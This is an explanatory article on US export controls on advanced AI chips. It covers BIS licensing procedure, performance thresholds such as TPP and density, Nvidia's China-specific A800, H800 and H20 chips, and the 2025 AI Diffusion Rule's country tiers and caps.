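# US export controls on advanced AI chips, and how firms seek licences to sell in China and the Middle East

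## How the United States controls the export of an AI chip

Export controls are rules that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for advanced AI chips and decides who gets a licence. The controls on these chips began in October 2022 with restrictions on sales to China. A year later, the United States tightened the performance limits and extended the controls to much of the Middle East and to Chinese-headquartered companies operating elsewhere. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, but formally withdrew it only in November 2026, in a rule that also restricted renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. People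 often compare the rules to the US tax code because they are complex and constantly revised, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

### Why chips

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers train a large model by running thousands of these chips together for weeks or months, then need many more to serve it to users. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) that training the most advanced models requires large clusters of advanced chips.

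Advanced AI chips are easier to stop at a border than the other ingredients of AI. Algorithms appear in published papers, data is easy to copy, and researchers change employers, but a chip is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture and ship, and few firms can do it. Nvidia designs most of these chips, AMD is its main US rival, and a few cloud companies such as Google design their own. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the leading designs, using machines and software from a small number of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

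The government's stated reason for the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation among the activities that advanced models could support. (The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules use "AI", because a presidential order changed the official term.) Most buyers of AI chips are commercial firms, but the same chip works equally well for a shop's chatbot and a weapons laboratory. The controls therefore apply to computing power itself, and a buyer with no military connection may still need a licence.

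### From the statute to the control list

The government's authority to control chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which the President signed on August 13, 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. The act authorises the government to keep a list of controlled items, require licences and prohibit unlicensed trade. It covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers between parties in a single foreign country, so a chip remains subject to US controls after its first sale.

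The Act also exempts these rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Many chip rules are therefore "interim final rules", which take effect before BIS collects comments. The November 2026 rule applied to exporters from the day it was published.

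Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, the President exercises export control powers through the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads. Commerce writes most of the rules, but its Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the November rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

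BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern commodities, software and technology. For years, BIS advised that the EAR did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, because this was a service. WilmerHale reads the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice.

The Commerce Control List, part of the EAR, gives each type of controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Some products containing a powerful chip already had another code, for instance because they encrypt data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a ".z" paragraph to nine existing entries to cover these products. Anything subject to the EAR but not listed is labelled EAR99 and can go to most buyers without a licence.

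### Measuring a chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets, by industry convention, count that step as two operations. Anyone who starts from a datasheet figure leaves out the 2 because the figure already includes it. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

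For the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, Nvidia's specification lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. According to a footnote in a copy of the datasheet, that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, and the rate without it is half as high. The regulation uses the rate without sparsity, so the value at 16 bits is about 989.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The value at 8 bits is the same, because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long. At 64 bits Nvidia lists 67 trillion operations per second, which gives only 4,288. The regulation takes the highest value a chip reaches at any bit length, so the H100 counts as roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest part of 3A090 begins.

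Two other measures are based on TPP. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a shipment or data centre, so an order of 1,000 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon, and using it extends the controls to some small but efficient chips. Whether a chip is covered also depends on its purpose. A chip that is not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its TPP is below 4,800. Above that level, it may still qualify for a licence exception, which allows exports that meet stated conditions without an individual licence.

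### Where the chip is going, and to whom

To determine whether the sale of an item on the control list needs a licence, the exporter has to look at the destination, the recipient and the use.

The EAR sort countries into groups. Three matter for AI chips: D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns, including much of the Middle East) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The rules exempt some close partners that appear in one of these groups. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which shipments of the most advanced chips have required a licence since November 2026.

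The headquarters test adds a requirement based on the recipient. A supplier needs a licence to sell to any company whose head office, or whose ultimate parent's head office, is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. The test therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. This requirement dates from November 2023. According to the National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), BIS restated it in May 2026 because companies across the industry were unsure whether it had survived the decision not to enforce the worldwide rule.

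Other restrictions depend on what the buyer does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 744 Control Policy* prohibits unlicensed exports of anything subject to the EAR for defined nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities. Part 744 now also contains the controls on supercomputers and on data centres that serve Chinese companies. It can restrict people as well as goods. Since October 2022, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) has required Americans to get a licence for specified activities that support the making of certain chips in China.

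The Entity List names particular foreign organisations. A supplier to a listed company usually needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, and BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019 and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, in December 2020. The restrictions on a listed company do not automatically apply to its affiliates. BIS issued a rule in 2025 to extend them to some affiliates, but announced that November that it was suspending the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

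### Chips made in Taiwan

All of this applies only to items that are "subject to the EAR", and here the geography of the industry causes a difficulty. An Nvidia chip may come out of a Taiwanese factory, go into a server in a third country and reach its buyer without ever touching American soil. The foreign direct product rule deals with this by looking at the tools. The version for AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, covers a foreign-made chip in either of two cases:

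- The chip is the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software, such as design tools.
- The plant that made the chip, or a major component of that plant, is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software. A "major component" means equipment essential to production, and testing machines count.

The chip must also fall under 3A090 or a related entry. Every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so in practice the rule covers every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. The rule originally applied only to chips bound for certain countries or for companies headquartered in China. The January 2025 rule extended it worldwide, and the November 2026 rule kept that extension but repealed most of the rest of the January 2025 rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A chip shipped from Taiwan to France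 is therefore subject to the EAR, although the French buyer will usually not need a licence.

Another version of the rule depends on the company involved rather than the chip's performance. Some companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, are marked with a footnote. If one of these companies is the purchaser, consignee or end user, the rule can cover much less advanced foreign-made items, including unfinished wafers, when their makers used the specified US technology.

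### The "is informed" letter

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company. Several end-use rules let it do this when there is an unacceptable risk that a given item or transaction will serve a restricted use. The letter takes effect on receipt and binds only the recipient, and BIS need not publish it. In late August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that one such letter had immediately required licences to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, six weeks before any general rule existed.

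A letter to an individual firm is the quickest instrument BIS has for controlling exports, and the hardest for outsiders to follow. Two firms with similar chips can face different rules until BIS writes to the second one or publishes a rule for everybody. The November 2026 rule also lets BIS send such letters about chips that might go to restricted data centres, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

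### From filing to decision

An exporter that needs a licence applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. According to the requirements reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748—Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, an application for AI chips must include the aggregate TPP of each item and a purchase order or equivalent contract, which may be conditional on approval. BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the quantity in the order, so a company cannot easily get a licence before finding a customer. Some sales to China need further certifications. BIS estimates that the basic form takes 29.4 minutes to complete, which almost certainly excludes the time spent negotiating the contract or investigating the buyer.

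The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 750* sets the timetable for licence applications, which starts when BIS registers the application. Within nine days, BIS checks the classification and either acts on the application itself, returns it because it is incomplete or no licence is needed, or refers it to other agencies. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, State considers both of these and several foreign-policy concerns, and Energy looks at nuclear proliferation. AI chips are controlled under 3A090 for regional stability, so they fall within the interests of both Defense and State.

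Each agency then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that wants a denial has to cite the legal basis for it, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. When the agencies disagree, the case climbs a ladder:

| Body | Who decides | Time to decide | Time for an agency to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair, after considering the agencies' views | 14 days | 5 days |
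| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Secretary of Commerce as chair | 11 days | 5 days |
| The President | The President | No limit stated | None |

If every stage takes its full time, the steps add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. Cases can take far longer, because the limit excludes time BIS spends waiting for answers from the applicant, negotiating conditions, checking the buyer abroad or seeking assurances from a foreign government.

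An application can end in one of four ways. BIS may approve it, or approve it with conditions, which the licensee must pass on in writing to the parties they bind. If BIS plans to deny the application, it sends a notice of intent to deny with its reasons and any changes that might lead to approval. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS changes its mind. BIS may also return the application without action, for instance because crucial information is missing. The exporter then has no licence, but BIS does not record a denial.

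A licence normally lasts four years and caps the number of chips and their value. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice, and can order the return of a shipment already on its way. A licence the applicant obtained with a false statement is void from the day of issue.

### Policy and results

Every licence requirement has a review policy, which is the agencies' starting point for judging applications. The two most common policies are the presumption of denial and case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Most AI chip applications for the United Arab Emirates now have a presumption of approval. The best-known figures on Huawei and SMIC suggest that a review policy may not reliably predict whether a licence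 will be granted.

In October 2021 Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's licensing data for Huawei and SMIC, covering November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021. According to a summary by the law firm Foley Hoag on Mondaq, BIS received 169 applications to supply Huawei, nominally under a presumption of denial. It approved 113, returned 48 without action and denied 2. The press reported an approval rate of 69%, which is based on the 163 applications with these outcomes. The rate for all 169 is 67%. For SMIC, BIS approved 188 of 206 applications, returned 17 and denied 1.

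Despite the presumption of denial, only two Huawei applications were denied and 113 were approved. This is less contradictory than it looks, because 105 of the approvals were for goods that ordinarily need no licence for China and needed one only because Huawei was on the Entity List. Exporters also presumably made few applications that they expected to be denied. However, nearly half of those ordinary goods were semiconductors. The returned applications deserve as much attention as the denials, because they covered $29.8 billion of proposed Huawei trade, compared with $57 million for the two denials. Foley Hoag thought it likely that some applicants had withdrawn in the face of opposition from BIS.

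The approved Huawei licences had a total value of $61 billion, and newspapers added SMIC's $42 billion to reach a headline figure of more than $100 billion. That figure did not measure sales. The Commerce Department replied that approvals do not represent shipments and that exporters use only about half of all licences (Asia Times, 2021). It also objected to the release of an "arbitrary snapshot". That objection is fair for a five-month period, although the department could have addressed it by publishing more. The same gap between approvals and shipments has since appeared with AI chips. Records that the House committee released in November 2026 show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

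## Performance thresholds and the chips designed to fall below them, 2022 to 2024

The first controls on AI chips were the "is informed" letters of August 2022. Nvidia, whose leading data-centre chip was then the A100, warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Fortune (2022) reported that AMD disclosed restrictions on its MI250 chip on the same day as Nvidia's disclosure.

BIS wrote to Nvidia under a section of the EAR that deals with military end uses and end users, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). In a filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, Nvidia said the requirement covered not only the A100 and H100 but also any future Nvidia chip whose peak speed and chip-to-chip transfer rate both reached roughly the A100's level. Nvidia therefore knew roughly what the thresholds would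 be, and that a chip had to reach both, before the public rule came out.

### The two-part test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the general rule on October 7, 2022. The rule took effect in phases, according to a BIS press release, and the chip controls started on October 21.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule on military grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, run electronic warfare and radar systems, and improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, made civilian and military uses hard to tell apart. The licence requirement therefore covered the whole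 country, with a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS expected about 1,600 extra applications a year.

Some public comments questioned this reasoning. One commenter pointed out that Chinese military systems mostly rely on older chips made in China, which US controls barely affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in 2023 that certain weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used for weapons design do need them. Another commenter saw the rule as part of a wider policy change. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible".

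A chip fell under the new entry 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

- **Speed.** Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more. BIS renamed this measure TPP a year later.
- **Bandwidth.** It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all its connections in both directions. Traffic between the chip and its volatile memory, where it keeps the data it is working on, did not count.

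The A100 only just met both conditions of the 2022 rule. Nvidia lists it at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying the two numbers gives a speed score of 4,992. Its NVLink connection, which joins the chips inside a server, carries 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had in effect set the thresholds at the level of a product already on the market. Requiring both conditions also kept gaming hardware such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 outside the rule, because that card, made for home computers, scores about 5,300 on speed but has no fast link to other chips.

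The same rule restricted supercomputers in China based on their total performance. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a room 65 feet square and 10 feet high. A supplier that knew its goods would go into such a machine could need a licence even for chips below the 3A090 thresholds.

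### Cutting the bandwidth: the A800 and H800

In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. In March 2023 the company cut the H100's link from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and sold the result as the H800. The H800 also lost nearly all of its 64-bit speed, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. Both chips kept their full memory and their full speed at the shorter bit lengths that AI developers use. The H800 therefore had the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but it needed no licence because its bandwidth was below the threshold.

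How much performance a buyer lost depended on how the buyer divided the work among chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers often split each of its layers across the eight chips in a server, which must exchange partial results several times per layer. Nvidia slowed NVLink, which carries this traffic. Data travels between servers over a separate, much slower network, typically at about 50 gigabytes per second in each direction for each chip, and the redesign left that network unchanged.

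By a rough calculation, training takes about 15% longer on H800s than on H100s if the chips sit idle whenever they exchange results. This assumes a model whose layers are as wide as those of OpenAI's GPT-3 (12,288 numbers for each token, or word fragment), split across eight chips running at half their peak 16-bit speed. The arithmetic for one token in one layer takes about 2.7 microseconds on either type of chip, while exchanging the results takes about 0.4 microseconds on H100s and 0.9 on H800s. Engineers can recover part of the lost time by scheduling arithmetic and communication at the same time, or by dividing the model in ways that send less data. Work that runs on a single chip is almost unaffected.

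The A800 and H800 made training somewhat slower and harder to program, but Chinese developers could still train at large scale, and they later trained well-known models on H800s.

Intel used the same approach. In July 2023 it launched a version of its Gaudi 2 accelerator for China with 21 Ethernet ports for connecting chips instead of 24. Each port carries 100 gigabits per second in each direction, so removing three cut the total bandwidth from exactly 600 gigabytes per second to 525.

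### The October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route with a new rule on October 17, 2023, writing that it had learned that chips outside the controls "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The reasons for the controls had also changed, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two rules. The 2022 rule focused on supercomputers and weapons calculations, while the 2023 rule named large AI models as a danger in their own right because they could help design weapons and speed up military decisions.

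The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was removing the bandwidth test, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the first rule. In one reply to a commenter in the rule's preamble, BIS says it kept the test, but the text of the new 3A090 doesn't contain one. Without the test, the H800's control status depended on its TPP of about 15,800, not its bandwidth.

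BIS also clarified how it measures speed. Commenters had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. The 2022 definition of bit length was also a problem, because it used the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results at 32 bits, so a literal reading could double a chip's score. TPP uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

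With the bandwidth test gone, a limit on speed per chip alone would have let a manufacturer sell many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the buyer to connect. The rule therefore also limits performance density, which is TPP divided by silicon area in square millimetres. Only logic silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. For example, three chips of 270 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 1,600, would match one restricted chip and use about as much silicon as a single A100. Each has a density of 5.93, just enough to put it under the strictest control.

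The full thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres are as follows.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification, after which BIS may require a licence |
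| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification, after which BIS may require a licence |

A data-centre chip can therefore avoid every requirement in 3A090 by having a TPP below 1,600 or a low enough performance density. The density must be below 3.2 for a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, and below 1.6 for a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800. Meeting the lower limit takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Chipmaking machines can print only about 850 square millimetres in one piece, so in practice a chip made from a single piece of silicon must have a TPP below 2,400 to avoid the requirements.

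For chips not meant for data centres, only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies. The RTX 4090, at about 5,300, was now covered, and a filing by Nvidia (2023) listed it among the affected products, along with the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40 and L40S. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### Notification for borderline chips

BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for the chips in 3A090.b and for gaming chips above 4,800. An exporter with a written purchase order from a buyer in China or another arms-embargoed country submits a notice through SNAP-R, the system used for licence applications. BIS and the other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a licence, according to the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and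 Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023). One notice covers all shipments under an order. Sales to military users do not qualify.

The procedure let the government review a borderline chip before it shipped, which it had no chance to do with the A800. A law firm's summary on Mondaq described these chips as a "gray zone" and warned that they could face further restrictions. The exception does not cover data-centre chips in 3A090.a, however close they are to the threshold, and chips below all the thresholds require no notice.

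BIS revised the procedure in April 2024, clarifying that computers containing a borderline chip also need notification (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access*, 2024). The same rule moved exports that need no notice, such as those to countries without an arms embargo, into a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized (press release on Publicnow, 2024).

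### Subsidiaries and third countries

Changing the thresholds did not address Chinese companies' access to restricted chips outside China. BIS cited public reports that some were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad, and the October 2023 rule included two measures to address this.

The headquarters test extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' operations abroad. It applies if the supplier knows who is receiving the chips, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS was thinking particularly of cloud providers. Without the test, a Chinese cloud company could have equipped a data centre in Germany with H100s and trained its models there. But because the test depends on who receives the chips, a Chinese developer could still rent H100s from a German company. BIS knew about this gap and asked cloud providers to comment on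 possible rules, but imposed none at the time.

The licence requirement was also extended to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (43 countries by one count on Mondaq), except for close partners that also appear in either of two more trusted groups. The destinations added included Vietnam, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, according to another summary on Mondaq. Israel was exempt, according to Nvidia's filing. BIS gave diversion to China as the reason for the change. Outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, applications had a presumption of approval unless the buyer failed the headquarters test, but Gulf buyers still had to wait for individual licences.

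The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, 30 days after its release, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. Nvidia had been trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline, and the change could force it to cancel as much as $5 billion of them, Fortune (2023) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The company expected no meaningful short-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was strong.

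Chinese customers had already had almost a year to buy A800s. According to Morningstar's *Nvidia*, they may have placed orders early to get ahead of the new limits. When commenters complained that the 2022 rule had started too abruptly, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, but the bandwidth test gave them about twice that long to stockpile chips.

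### The H20

By November 2023, Nvidia had reportedly prepared three more data-centre chips for China, each just below one of the new limits. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the minimum of 1,600. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, just below 3.2. The H20, the most powerful of the three, has a TPP just below 2,400 and a density below 3.2.

The H20 uses the same basic silicon as the H100, with a large part of the processing circuitry switched off. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 296 trillion at 8 bits, so:

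TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The silicon measures 814 square millimetres, which gives:

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The H20's TPP of 2,368 was below both 4,800 and 2,400, so only the two conditions that started at 1,600 could apply. These required a performance density of at least 5.92 and at least 3.2, and the H20 met neither. It therefore fell outside 3A090, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence or a notification. Its TPP was only 1.3% below the practical ceiling of 2,400.

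The disabled parts of the H20 also lower its density, because the definition counts the whole area of the silicon, including circuits that do not work. A chip of the same speed with an area of 740 square millimetres or less would have had a density of at least 3.2 and needed a notification.

| Chip | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Chip-to-chip link (GB per second) | Memory | Memory speed (TB per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
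|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 80 GB | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | 80 GB | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 80 GB | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 80 GB | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 96 GB | 4.0 | Not yet on sale | No |

*Figures are for the versions that fit Nvidia's multi-chip servers, with 80 GB of memory in the case of the A100 and A800. GB = gigabytes, TB = terabytes.*

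For training, the H20 was far weaker than the chips it replaced. Matching the peak speed of one H800 takes almost seven H20s and about 5,400 square millimetres of silicon instead of 814. Nothing in 3A090 stops a Chinese company from buying seven slow chips in place of a fast one, but the density limit means the company has to pay for, house and power much more silicon. The H20 did improve on the H800 in its connection to other chips. The rules no longer limited that bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900-gigabyte-per-second link that it had removed from the H800.

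In early 2024 AMD sought clearance to sell a slower AI chip in China, reportedly called the MI309, but US officials told the company that the chip was still too powerful to sell without a licence. AMD later shipped a different chip, the MI308, to China. Intel planned reduced-performance versions of its Gaudi 3 for China.

### What the thresholds did not measure

The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory capacity or speed, and the old bandwidth test explicitly excluded memory traffic. This omission matters little for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, but much more for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users.

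A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, so it can write at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with about 48 on the H100. The arithmetic for 57 tokens would take the H20 less than 3% of a second, so its slow processor hardly matters. The H20 also has 26 gigabytes of memory left over, compared with 10 on the H100, for the running record the model keeps of each conversation.

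The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once, because each pass through memory can serve several users but the chip must do separate arithmetic for each. In this example the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users, and the H100 produces more tokens in total above about 44. The H100 is also much quicker at reading a long prompt, because it can process all the words at once. Real services mix these kinds of work, and long conversations favour the H20 because their records take up memory and have to be read again for every token. For a company that mainly wanted to run models, the H20 could compete with a chip that scored almost seven times higher on the government's measure.

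In its 2023 rule, BIS described the new thresholds as a way to catch chips useful for *training* advanced AI with military applications. Leaving the H20 below those thresholds is consistent with that aim. But many of the dangers BIS listed, such as cyber attacks, target recognition and battlefield decision-making, come from running a trained model.

### Evasion or compliance?

Nvidia maintained that it had followed the rule. In November 2022, it told The Verge that the A800 passed the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit, according to a news item reposted by technology24foryou (2023). Nvidia seems to have been legally correct, because the rule covered only chips that reached both of the thresholds BIS had published. When BIS objected to the results, it changed the thresholds and did not accuse Nvidia of a violation.

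Nvidia's critics focus on the purpose of the controls. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, and Nvidia sold China chips that trained it almost as well as the restricted ones. Fortune described the 2023 rule as closing a "loophole", and BIS wrote about preventing "technical workarounds".

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers at a defence conference in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off in a way that still enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Later that month, however, she said that Nvidia could and should sell all but its most powerful AI chips to China, because most AI chips would have commercial uses. She also said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had assured her that the company did not want to break the rules and only wanted to know what they were.

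The two statements are hard for a chip designer to reconcile. A company that may sell chips below a limit will build the best chip that fits below it, since a weaker one would lose customers to Chinese rivals. BIS had acknowledged in the 2023 rule that its controls might create opportunities for those rivals. If the government also objects to chips that come close to the limit, the company has to guess how much lower the real limit is. The notification procedure partly solved this problem by letting BIS judge borderline products one at a time, but the H20 also fell below the performance range it covered.

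When a commenter argued that companies' own compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". That applies well to the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded to a two-part test as a profit-seeking company could be expected to, and the larger mistake was in the rule, which let a chip with three times the threshold speed avoid control with a moderate cut in bandwidth. The case against the H20 is weaker, because the 2023 thresholds did force Nvidia to give up about 85% of the H100's speed. BIS also had plenty of time to act if it thought the H20 too capable, but it did not require a licence until April 2025, sixteen months after Raimondo's warning and under a different administration.

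## The worldwide licence rule of January 2025 and why it was never enforced

At the end of 2024, a company in India, Poland or Brazil could buy any number of H100s without a US licence. The headquarters test prohibited sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies there, but no official saw an order before the chips shipped. BIS was still concerned about purchases through foreign subsidiaries. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it extended the licence requirement worldwide.

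The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put countries into three groups and capped how much computing power most of them could buy. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Three groups of countries

The worldwide licence requirement covered the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, and the computers that contain them. Its effect depended on the buyer's country.

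The most trusted group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments acted to prevent diversion and whose firms it expected to use advanced AI in the common interest. A buyer there needed no licence if it signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group. Both the buyer and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the group, so a Polish company's data centre in Germany did not qualify.

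The rule treated Macau and the 22 arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5 most strictly, keeping the presumption of denial for all of them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists these destinations, which include China, Russia and Iran but also Cambodia and Nicaragua.

Every other country was in the middle group, including India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120, although subtracting the other two groups from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves about 150.

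### The national cap and the exemption for small orders

Each country in the middle group had the same cap, an aggregate TPP of 790 million for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Newer chips would have used up the allowance faster. The National Law Review (2026) gives an approximate TPP of 36,000 for Nvidia's B200, and at that figure the cap would have allowed about 21,900 chips. The cap also ignored population, so India had the same allowance as Malta.

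BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until the licences for a country reached the cap, and with a policy of denial after that. Buyers in each country would in effect have competed for what was left, and BIS planned to publish running totals. A government could double its country's cap, to about 99,800 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. The list of countries that had done so was blank when BIS published the rule.

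Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s

Chips bought under this exemption did not count towards the national cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and give BIS a certificate in which the buyer confirmed that it was within its limit. BIS treated all companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer, so a firm could not get more exempt chips by buying through subsidiaries. A smuggler with 30 apparently unrelated companies might still have bought more chips in one year than the national cap allowed in three.

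### Validated end users

Operators of large data centres could avoid the cap if BIS approved them in advance. BIS had created a programme for such approvals in October 2024, and the January rule divided it into national and universal authorisations.

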